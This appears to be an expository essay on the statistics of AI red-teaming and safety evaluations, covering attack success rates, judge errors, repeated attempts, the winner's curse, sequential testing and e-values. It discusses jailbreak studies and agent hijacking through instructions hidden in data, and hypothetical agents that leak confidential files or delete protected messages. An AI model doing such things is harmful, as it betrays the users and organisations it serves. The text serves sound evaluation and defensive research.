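*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that someone first has to define. People often read the rate as a direct measure of safety instead. The paper defines the quantity with a *threat model*, which has three parts: the criteria for success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining attempts, such as counting a goal as achieved if any of ten attempts works.

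For the office agent, success might mean that a confidential file reaches an outside address. The goals would be the files that attackers want, in realistic proportions. The conditions might allow an attacker to send the agent ten emails but not to change its instructions. These choices define a true probability of success, which the measured rate estimates.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. One is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Their example of a violation is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a problem that no sample size would fix. A comparison between types of risk can have the same problem. If the office agent leaks files more often than it deletes messages, the reason may be that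 the auditor wrote harder scenarios about leaks.

The other condition is *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to. Test prompts can violate this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a widely cited study by Chu and colleagues (2024), and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be clearly harmless.

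Judges can violate it too. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models. A TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% produce the lower figure, and 90% and 30% produce the higher one.

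The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) that the paper cites, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while using ChatGPT as the judge gave 64% and 36%.

### One attempt or many

If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$. One company could report 2% and another 87% for identical agents, so a reader cannot compare the two numbers.

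Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published work on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each prompt and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, but for the established method they generated only one response per prompt. With 392 independent tries, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

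To find out how much the retries contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings that Huang and colleagues had used. The settings control how randomly the model chooses its words. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the single-attempt success rate stayed around 20%, except at some even more random settings that Chouldechova's team added. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the randomness increased.

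This happened because more randomness made many individual prompts less likely to work but moved others from practically no chance to a small one. A prompt with a 5% chance of working on each attempt has a 92% chance of working at least once in 49 attempts. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model also showed a clearer rise in its single-attempt rate, so retries don't explain all of its increase.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the smaller model 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a very random setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested on that model reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who reports a many-attempt rate for a new attack should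 show that it beats repeating the plain request.

The formula for repeated attempts works for one scenario at a time. If it is applied to the average failure rate across scenarios, it overstates the many-attempt rate whenever the scenarios' failure rates differ. Suppose agent A fails 2% of the time in every scenario, while agent B always fails in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest. On single attempts, A looks safer, at 2% against 5%. Over 100 attempts per scenario, A fails at least once in 87% of scenarios, while B still fails in only 5%.

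Real attacks also vary a great deal. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks by hiding instructions in its data. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been practically 100%, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working.

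The right number of attempts depends on the threat. An employee's routine request to the office agent allows one attempt, while an outsider who can email the agent all day can make many. If evaluators save the outcome of every attempt, they can use the same data to calculate the success rate after one, ten or 100 attempts.

A single setting in Petri switches between the two kinds of rate. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Petri averages the scores from repeated runs of a seed by default but can keep the maximum instead. If a behavior appears in 20% of independent runs, keeping the maximum of five runs would make it appear in 67% of results.

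### Comparing models that meet different scenarios

An adaptive auditor gives each model a different test. One agent may delete the protected messages at once, while another refuses and faces twelve more turns of argument. The models' rates are still comparable if they estimate the same quantity. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measuring toxic speech in Canada requires different procedures for English and French but a shared definition of toxic speech. An evaluator comparing models can define the shared quantity by holding either the scenarios or the search effort constant.

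*Fixed shared scenarios* make small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old and new versions of the office agent each run once on the same 300 scenarios. Both fail on 20 scenarios, only the old version fails on another 15, and only the new version fails on another 4. The failure rate is 11.7% for the old version and 8% for the new one. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence of a difference. A paired test uses only the 19 scenarios where the versions disagreed. If the versions were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur about 2% of the time.

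Bloom can keep the system prompt and user message identical for every model, but only in single-turn conversations. In longer conversations, saved scenarios give every model the same starting point, but the auditor's later messages differ from model to model. Comparing models on the same scenarios still helps, but less than it would if the messages were identical.

A shared set may miss the new model's particular faults. CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for the upgraded model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace and testing on the others. The success rate on those other tasks was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Testing with only the existing attacks had therefore made the upgraded model look far more secure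 than it was. But the 81% doesn't show which version is safer, because that would require an equally thorough search for attacks on the older one.

*Equal search effort* means giving the same auditor the same budget against each model. The estimand is then the chance that such a search succeeds, which is closer to what a company needs to know about a persistent attacker. The evaluator has to decide what to equalize, since the same number of conversations can involve very different numbers of turns or hours of expert work. The result also depends on the budget, as agents A and B showed, so it is best to report success at several budgets.

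The same auditor may also be better at attacking one model than another. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that Claude Opus 4.1 was most effective in conversation, while GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments. Using more than one auditor, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0 with two, at least shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of auditor.

With either approach, the scoring rules must stay the same for both models. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* also recommends checking for audits that went wrong, for example because the auditor never set up a coherent scenario, and dropping or rerunning them. This is sensible, but it can bias the comparison. If the auditor tends to get stuck when a model refuses firmly, dropping the stuck audits removes conversations in which that model behaved well. The evaluator should set the exclusion rule before seeing the target's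 scores and report how many audits the rule removed for each model.

For an update to the office agent, I would expect neither approach to be enough alone.

The company could run 300 shared scenarios on both versions to learn whether known problems have become rarer, and then 30 fresh searches against each version to look for new ones. The searches would reveal only large differences in how easily the auditor succeeds. A drop from 12 successful searches out of 30 to 6 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

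## Separating the search for failures from their measurement

An ordinary confidence interval requires a frozen procedure, but evaluators usually learn which scenarios are worth measuring from an adaptive search. In the simplest sound design, the auditor first searches freely, then the evaluator freezes the scenarios found and estimates the failure rate from new rollouts.

### The winner's curse

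Suppose an auditor tests the office agent on 20 families of scenarios, such as pressure from a manager or an approval that names the wrong mailbox, with 20 rollouts each. Unknown to the auditor, the agent fails 10% of the time in every family. A typical family produces two failures, but by chance some produce none and others four or five. The family with the most failures will have 4.8 on average, a rate of 24%. If the auditor then runs 100 fresh rollouts of that family, the expected failure rate is 10%.

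This overestimate is the *winner's curse*, which affects anyone who picks the most extreme of many noisy results and reports it from the same data. An ordinary 95% interval gives little protection. In 20% of such searches, the worst of the 20 families will have six or more failures in its 20 rollouts. Six failures give an interval of 12% to 54%, which excludes the true rate.

The winner's curse can occur even when an auditor tests only one family. If the family's true failure rate is 10% and the auditor reports the observed rate only when at least four of 20 rollouts fail, the reported rate will average 22%.

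*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the problem. When the selection data are fresh, the best-looking of $K$ candidates overstates its true value on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured values, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, $\sigma$ is 6.7 percentage points, $h^2$ is zero and $\kappa_{20}$ is 1.87, so the formula gives 12.5 points. (The exact figure is 14, because counts this small are not quite normal.) If half the variance reflected real differences between families, about half of the worst family's lead over the average would disappear on a retest.

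Larger samples help, but slowly. With 200 rollouts per family, the highest observed failure rate would still be about 14%, and the search would take 4,000 rollouts. Searching with 400 rollouts and then measuring one family with 100 fresh ones takes only 500.

Fresh rollouts correct the estimate for the chosen family, but the auditor may still have chosen the wrong family. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, uses the term *regret* for the amount by which the selected option falls short of the best one. An auditor might pick a family that fails 15% of the time when another fails 30% of the time. Fresh rollouts would correctly estimate the 15% rate but leave the worse family unmeasured, so it is sensible to carry several families forward. This makes each interval slightly wider. If the company measures three families with 100 rollouts each and wants 95% confidence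 that all three intervals contain the true failure rates, ten failures in one family give an interval of 4% to 19%, compared with 5% to 18% if it measures only one family.

### From search to measurement

The order of work is as follows.

1. The auditor searches by any method and logs every attempt.
2. People check the apparent failures and rerun them.
3. The evaluator describes each family worth measuring as a recipe that can produce new scenarios, and fixes the list of families.
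4. The evaluator freezes the rest of the procedure, including the number of rollouts.
5. The generator writes fresh scenarios, the target runs in each of them, and the evaluator reports the rate for every family on the list.

An adaptive search is the right tool for the first step, finding failures. *CART* (2026), an automated system that uses each test to help choose the next, found more failures than replaying fixed prompts did for every target that had a baseline. The paper states that these results don't estimate failure rates in deployment.

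The second step matters because many of the failures found by the search may be false positives. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human validation confirmed only 19 of 312 automatically flagged failures. A failure may also be real but hard to repeat, so *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often each discovered vulnerability recurs in independent trials.

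The scenario generator, the auditor, the judge, the threshold for counting a failure and the version of the target have to stay fixed during the measurement.

Any examples in the generator's prompt are part of the generator. Evaluators naturally paste in the failures they found, which can narrow the family of scenarios without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent fails in 2% of wrong-mailbox scenarios, and nearly all of those failures involve a departing employee. A generator that imitates them may put a departing employee in every new scenario and produce a failure rate close to 100%. That rate would be correct for scenarios with departing employees but far too high for wrong-mailbox scenarios overall.

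The auditor may keep its notes from the search, such as which arguments persuaded the target, as long as it doesn't add to them during the measured rollouts. The judge's instructions and threshold have to be final before anyone sees the new scores. If 12 of 100 rollouts score at least 7 out of 10 and another seven score exactly 6, an evaluator who sets the threshold afterwards can report either 12% or 19%. The target needs a fixed version number, system prompt and set of tools, since a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name.

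The evaluator should also run the measurement only once. If the true rate is 10%, and someone measures it twice with 100 rollouts each time and reports the lower result, the reported rate will average about 8.3%. Reusing the fresh scenarios after each repair to the agent causes a similar bias.

Information from the search can also leak through related scenarios. Some Bloom suites, for example, consist of ten groups of five close variations. If an evaluator splits such a suite in half at random, only about one group in 20 will land entirely on one side. The "fresh" half will then mostly contain variations of scenarios the auditor has already used, so the evaluator has to keep each group together in one half.

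Fresh rollouts remove the effect of luck in the search, but not the judge's systematic errors. Suppose the judge mistakes archiving for deletion in one family and wrongly flags 15% of the clean rollouts there. If the true failure rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 23.5%. This error makes the search more likely to select that family, and it will inflate the rate in the fresh sample too. A second judge may not remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that bias can remain even when selection and evaluation use separate predictive models trained on separate data. People therefore need to read some of the measured rollouts as well as the search hits.

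### SIREN

Sometimes the company has only a fixed bank of test material and must use different parts of it for selection and measurement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They built it for prompt tuning, in which a program tries many prompts on benchmark questions and keeps the one that scores best. The winner's curse makes a model look too accurate in prompt tuning and makes a family of scenarios look too dangerous in a safety search.

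SIREN starts when the tuning is over.

1. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of $K$ candidate prompts and sets aside a pool of questions that the tuning program never used.
2. The evaluator splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each candidate's average score $S_k$ on the scoring half determines its weight, $q_k = e^{S_k/\tau} / \sum_{\ell} e^{S_\ell/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the leader.
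4. The weights are then applied to the candidates' scores $T_k$ on the held-out half, which gives $\sum_k q_k T_k$.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 with ten random splits and averages the ten results.

The result is the expected score of a rule that deploys candidate $k$ with probability $q_k$. The weights are smooth because if the rule always picked the leader, one question could change which candidate wins, and the usual approximations for uncertainty would no longer hold. In simulations with two candidates of similar quality, nominal 95% intervals based on picking the leader contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

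The confidence interval comes from a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data many times. SIREN first calculates how much each question influenced the final estimate. A question influences the estimate directly through the held-out scores, and indirectly through the weights in splits where it was in the scoring half. The bootstrap multiplies each question's influence (after subtracting the average) by a random number from a standard normal distribution and adds up the results. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of questions. The bootstrap must reweight questions rather than splits because the ten splits reuse the same questions and are far from independent.

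Zhang and colleagues also simulated the winner's curse with equally good candidates that each answered the same 500 questions. The best score overstated true performance by 1.5 percentage points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. In 94% of trials, a developer who tried 50 prompts appeared to beat one who tried three, although their systems were equally good. SIREN's bias was at most 0.4 points. A safety evaluator would make the equivalent mistake by searching one model harder than another and then comparing their worst families.

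The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested 176 combinations of the two subjects, 11 open-weight models, two tuning programs and four budgets. The shortlists had six or ten candidates, and the evaluation pools had 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. They compared each method with the long-run average of the smoothly weighted rule. SIREN was off by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 1.85 for the best observed score. SIREN was also right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 cases, compared with 109 for the best observed score.

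Most of that advantage comes from the choice of reference. The experiments set $\tau$ to 1, which spreads the weight almost evenly. A candidate that scores 40% gets a weight only 1.1 times that of one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best candidate should beat it even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target instead, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best observed score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 cases. This second comparison treats the observed questions as the entire population, so it can't show how far the winner's score would fall on new ones. The simulations are better evidence for the winner's curse.

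SIREN's guarantees are conditional on the completed search. Its interval applies to the frozen shortlist, and another run of the tuning program might have produced a different shortlist. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran one tuning program ten times, on five development samples with two random seeds each. The weighted rule from one run, which they had picked in advance, scored 0.47 points below the average of the prompts that all ten runs returned (95% interval from 2.98 points below to 1.89 above). That interval is too wide to establish agreement to within one point, the margin they had set beforehand.

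Several parts of SIREN carry over to safety scenarios. The evaluator can freeze the shortlist, select and measure on different material, repeat the split so that the result doesn't depend on one random division, and base the uncertainty on scenarios instead of splits. The whole method fits best when the company has, say, 300 office tasks and ten kinds of pressure that the auditor can apply to each task. The tasks then replace SIREN's questions, and the kinds of pressure replace its prompts. If every family has its own scenarios, there is no shared set of tasks to split, so the evaluator has to split each family separately.

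SIREN's weighting is poorly suited to safety evaluations. Suppose the agent fails 40% of the time under one kind of pressure and 5% under each of nine others. With $\tau = 1$, SIREN's estimate would be about 10%. With $\tau = 0.1$ it would be about 33%, but weights this concentrated are closer to picking a single winner, which brings back some of the problem that the smooth weights were meant to avoid. A company that cares about its agent's worst behavior should report a separate rate for each family on the shortlist.

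### Combining two stages into one test

Discarding the search data is safe but wasteful, and medical statisticians have long had an alternative. In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers look at early results and may then change the number of patients or drop a treatment. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the council that coordinates drug regulators' rules, warns that ordinary analysis is usually unreliable for these trials. For example, if researchers choose the sample size based on the estimated effect and then use an ordinary analysis, the probability of a Type I error can more than double.

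A *combination test* avoids this by calculating a separate p-value for each stage and combining the two by a rule fixed in advance. The simplest rule is Fisher's product test, which rejects the hypothesis if $P_1 \cdot P_2 \le c$. When the hypothesis is true and the p-values are independent and uniform, the test rejects with probability $c(1-\ln c)$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $c \approx 0.0087$.

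Suppose the company wants to test the hypothesis that the agent fails in at most 10% of wrong-mailbox scenarios. In the first stage, seven of 40 rollouts fail, so $P_1 \approx 0.0995$. To reject the hypothesis, the second stage then needs a p-value of at most $0.0087/0.0995 \approx 0.087$. The evaluator may read all the transcripts before deciding how many rollouts to run next. Fifteen failures in 100 new rollouts would be enough, since they give $P_2 \approx 0.073$. A 5% test on those 100 rollouts alone would need 16 failures.

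The evaluator must fix the hypothesis, the first-stage test and the rule for combining the stages before the first rollout. The evaluator can design the second stage after seeing the first-stage results, but must finish the design before collecting any second-stage data. The reason for a change doesn't have to be in the original plan. In ICH's example, researchers intend to continue with the more effective of two doses, but then see an unexpected safety problem with the higher one. A good method lets them take that into account. Similarly, an auditor who had planned to continue with the most frequent failure could switch to a rarer one that destroys data.

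The hypothesis can't change between stages. If the evaluator makes the scenarios harder after the first stage, the second p-value tests a different failure rate and the product is meaningless. The first p-value also has to account for any selection. If wrong-mailbox approvals were the worst of 20 families, the simplest correction multiplies $P_1$ by 20. Here the result exceeds 1, so it is set to 1. The second stage would then need a p-value of 0.0087, whereas a test that ignored the first stage would need only 0.05. So after a broad search with weak signals, the company is better off discarding the search data. If the signal is strong, the first stage is still worth keeping. For example, if 11 of the 40 rollouts had failed, the corrected $P_1$ would be 0.029, and 13 failures in the next 100 would be enough.

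In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) proved that such designs are formally equivalent to tests built on sequential *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. In a sequence, each e-value must meet this condition given the earlier ones. The evaluator multiplies the e-values and rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level if the product reaches 20.

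To translate a combination test, let $\alpha$ be the overall error rate and let $A$ be the error rate that remains available for the second stage. Let $\psi$ be 1 if the test finally rejects and 0 if it doesn't. The two e-values are

$$E_1 = \frac{A}{\alpha}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{\psi}{A}$$

In the wrong-mailbox example, $A$ is 0.087 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so $E_1$ is about 1.75. If the second stage leads to rejection, $E_2$ is about 11.4 and the product is 20; otherwise the product is zero. Conversely, multiplying the product of any sequence of e-values by $\alpha$ and capping the result at 1 gives the error rate still available at each stage.

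Combination tests are designed to use the whole 5%, which makes them more likely to detect a real problem in a study with a few planned stages. Tests based on e-values usually have less power, but an inconclusive product such as 8 is still usable evidence, and the evaluator can decide later to collect more data and continue multiplying. A failed combination test leaves a product of zero, which stays zero however much data is added. Brannath and Fischer show that a test can't have the full benefit of both approaches.

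A valid test doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. If the evaluator continued with a family because its first stage looked bad, pooling the two stages brings back part of the winner's curse. Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials*, note that under the guideline, the main estimate should generally have little or no bias. A safety evaluator can most easily meet that standard by using both stages for the decision and only the second for the reported rate.

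### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Cost | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Split an existing bank | No new scenarios, but the held-out part can't guide the search | Failure rates in the population that the bank represents |
| Generate fresh scenarios | New scenarios and rollouts for every family measured | The failure rate of each family under the frozen generator |
| Combination test | Planning before the first stage; often fewer new rollouts | A yes-or-no decision about a hypothesis stated before the first stage |

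Splitting is most attractive when the bank is a random sample of real requests, because the held-out half is then one too. But splitting measures rare families poorly. If the company splits 400 requests in half and a family makes up 5% of them, only about ten held-out requests will belong to it. Four failures in those ten give an interval of 12% to 74% for the family's failure rate. A generator could write 100 scenarios for the same family, and 40 failures would give an interval of 30% to 50%, but the company would no longer know how well the scenarios represent real requests.

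For most adaptive audits, fresh generation is the best default. The interesting families usually emerge during the search, so the auditor has no hypothesis to state beforehand and therefore no valid first-stage p-value. A combination test is more useful for a follow-up audit, when the company already has a short list of suspected weaknesses and each rollout is expensive, for instance because an expert has to read it.

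None of these designs makes up for a search that missed something. If the auditor tried only email scenarios, a generator fixed to match the results will never produce one about calendars. Ten thousand fresh rollouts would measure the email failure rates very precisely, but not whether the agent cancels other people's meetings. The company can reduce this risk by using part of the measurement budget on a broader generator that doesn't depend on the search results. That generator can still miss rare scenarios. If it produces a calendar scenario once in 200 draws on average, 100 draws have only a 39% chance of including one, and a 95% chance takes about 600 draws.

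## Choosing test items as results arrive and stopping early

A measurement with a fixed number of rollouts is easy to analyze but often wasteful. If the agent fails in five of the first 20 rollouts, the company learns little from the next 280. When the bank of scenarios is fixed, an evaluator can save rollouts by stopping once the evidence is strong enough, or by running the most informative scenarios first. Both methods make the test depend on its own results, but statisticians know how to correct for each.

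### Looking at the results early

If the company plans 500 rollouts, runs an ordinary 5% test after every 100, and stops at the first significant result, the overall Type I error rate is 14%. It exceeds 5% because each look is another chance of a false alarm, but it is less than the 25% you would get by adding the five chances, because the looks share data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 8% for two equally spaced looks, 19% for ten, 37% for 100 and 53% for 1,000.

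The simplest fix is to use a stricter threshold each time the evaluator checks the results. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 1.6% each time keeps the overall error rate at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) applied a method of this kind to 206 models on a vision-language leaderboard. Stopping once the confidence interval narrowed to ±2.5 percentage points cut the amount of evaluation needed by 80%. Much of that reduction comes from accepting a less precise answer, and a smaller fixed test would achieve that part too. But checking early means the evaluator doesn't have to guess the right sample size beforehand.

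Their method requires the evaluator to decide in advance how many times to check the results, and it assumes that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed. The normality assumption is a problem for safety tests. At a 1% failure rate, a batch of 100 rollouts contains one failure on average, which is far too few for a normal approximation. A test that works with exact counts is better for rare failures.

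### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two specific failure rates by tracking how much more probable the results are under one than under the other. Say the company considers 1% acceptable and 5% unacceptable. A failure is five times as likely under the second rate, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 5. Each clean rollout multiplies it by $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$. After $f$ failures and $s$ clean rollouts, the ratio is

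$$5^f \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^s$$

The test stops when the ratio leaves a range that depends on the error rates the company will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting the 1% rate when it is true, and $\beta$ the chance of accepting it when the true rate is 5%. Wald's approximate upper limit is $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and his approximate lower limit is $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. An agent with no failures reaches the lower limit after 55 rollouts, and each failure delays that by about 40 rollouts.

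*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check whether an AI agent has got worse. The test's main advantage, the paper notes, is that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when the true rate is one of the two being compared.

Reaching the lower limit is evidence against a 5% failure rate, but it doesn't establish a rate of 1%. After 55 rollouts with no failures, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 5.3%.

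### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

The same ratio can be used without a lower limit or a stopping plan. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the standard explanation, in which a gambler bets against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the agent fails at most 1% of the time. The gambler starts with $1, and each rollout multiplies the money by 5 if the agent fails and by 0.96 if it doesn't.

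If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.95}{0.99} = 1$$

If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. So whenever the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected money is at most $1 under any stopping rule. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an *e-process*.

The property implies *Ville's inequality*: if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If a gambler who quits on first reaching $20 got there more than 5% of the time, the average holding would exceed the starting $1, which is impossible with bets that are fair or worse. The company can therefore check after every rollout, stop or continue for any reason, and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the money ever reaches $20.

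Three failures multiply the money by 125, and 44 clean rollouts reduce that to about 20.4, so three failures within 47 rollouts are enough to reject. One more clean rollout before the third failure would leave the total just below the rejection threshold.

| Failures | Latest rollout at which they are enough | Ordinary p-value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 47 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 87 | 1.2% |
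| 5 | 127 | 0.9% |

The last column shows that if the company can check the results as often as it likes, it needs results that would be significant at about the 1% level in an ordinary test.

Whether the e-process uses fewer rollouts than a fixed test depends on the agent's true failure rate. A fixed test that rejects after four or more failures needs 132 rollouts for a 90% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate. For the same chance with the e-process, the company must be willing to run up to 189 rollouts. If the failure rate is 5%, the e-process will stop after about 79 on average, but if the agent is sound, it will usually run all 189.

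*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives an approximation for planning. The expected length of a betting test approaches $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average growth per trial in the log of the money. In the example, the formula gives 73 rollouts when the failure rate is 5%, because the growth is then 0.041 per rollout. With no limit on the length, the actual average is about 87 rollouts, because the last failure usually raises the money well above $20.

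The test can be very slow when the true rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of 3%, the money grows only a fifth as fast as at 5%. Below about 2.5%, it tends to shrink, so the test may never reject an agent that fails at twice the acceptable rate. The gambler can guard against this by putting half the dollar on a 5% rate and half on a 2% rate. If the true rate is 5%, this split delays rejection by at most about 17 rollouts on average.

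### Clearing an agent

A company that wants to show that its agent is safe has to bet against the hypothesis that the agent fails at least 1% of the time. The boldest bet is that the agent never fails. Each clean rollout then multiplies the money by $1/0.99$, which takes it from \$1 to \$20 after 299 clean rollouts, the same number as in the fixed test for a 1% bound. But a single failure loses all the money, and the test can never recover.

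A more cautious gambler bets on a failure rate of 0.1%. Each clean rollout multiplies the money by about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. With no failures, the company needs 332 rollouts instead of 299. With one failure, it needs 587, whereas a fixed test that allowed for one failure from the start would need 473. In exchange for the extra rollouts, the company doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. The method also prevents it from restarting the count after each failure, because the gambler's money still reflects every earlier failure.

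Each bet has to cover a complete rollout. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that treating dependent turns of a conversation as separate observations can lead to false claims that one model beats another (*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, 2026). Their method groups observations that may depend on one another and calculates the evidence from the group averages.

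### Confidence sequences

If the company wants to estimate the failure rate as well as make a decision, it can run a separate gambler against every possible rate and keep the rates whose gambler has never reached $20. This gives an interval after each rollout, and there is a 95% probability that every interval in the series contains the true rate. Such a series is called a *confidence sequence*. The company can stop whenever the current interval is narrow enough.

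These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For 12 failures in 100 rollouts, the ordinary 95% interval is 6% to 20%. If each gambler spreads the money evenly over all alternative failure rates, the interval is 4% to 25%. Narrowing it to the width of the ordinary interval would take about 270 rollouts at the same failure rate. A better betting strategy can reduce the difference, but the interval will always be somewhat wider because the guarantee covers every possible stopping point.

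Some tools use Bayesian stopping rules instead. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops when a credible interval, the range likely to contain the true value given a prior and the results so far, is narrow enough. If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times as wide, so testing continues longer and a rare success has more chance to appear. The same adjustment makes sense for rare failures. But a credible interval doesn't come with Ville's guarantee, so a company that needs to limit its error rate would have to check such a rule by simulation.

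### Why the raw average is wrong when results choose the scenarios

In the bank of 1,000 scenarios described earlier, the program draws each of the 50 promising scenarios with probability 0.0162 and each of the others with probability 0.0002. If the agent fails on 20 of the promising scenarios and 19 of the others, its failure rate on the whole bank is 3.9%. But 81% of the draws are promising scenarios, so the raw failure rate will settle near 33%.

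*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this. The evaluator multiplies each result by 0.001, the probability each scenario would have under equal sampling, and divides it by the scenario's actual selection probability. A failure on a promising scenario then counts as 0.062 failures, and one on any other scenario counts as 5. In the long run, the two groups contribute 2.0 and 1.9 percentage points, which add up to the correct 3.9%. If the auditor revises the list along the way, each weight has to use the probabilities at the time of the draw.

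The weighted estimate of the failure rate is right on average, but it can be very noisy when the program is tuned to find failures. After 300 draws, its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if the program had drawn uniformly from the whole bank. Nearly half of the agent's failures lie outside the promising group, where the program seldom draws, and each one it finds there moves the estimate by 1.7 points. The standard error would be lowest, at 0.9 points, if only 19% of the draws went to the promising scenarios.

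(The same weighting can estimate rare failures in deployment, with the frequencies of real requests in place of equal shares.)

### Active testing

*Active testing* chooses which items to label so as to estimate a model's average performance from as few labels as possible. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts where the target is likely to do badly, and the program favors those items. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, corrected for the uneven selection with the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. If the evaluator picks $M$ items from a pool of $N$ without repeats, the estimate is

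$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = (1 - c_m) + c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$th item picked (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, in a safety test), $q_m$ is the probability with which the program picked it from those remaining, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is what that probability would have been if all of them had equal chances. The fraction $c_m = (N-M)/(N-m)$ is the share of the items left after this pick that the evaluator will never test. All the weights are 1 if the remaining items are equally likely to be picked at every step, or if the evaluator tests the whole pool. In the office example with 300 picks, the first scenario would get a weight of 0.34 if it was promising and 3.8 if it wasn't, compared with 0.062 and 5 before. The weights are less extreme because no scenario can come up twice.

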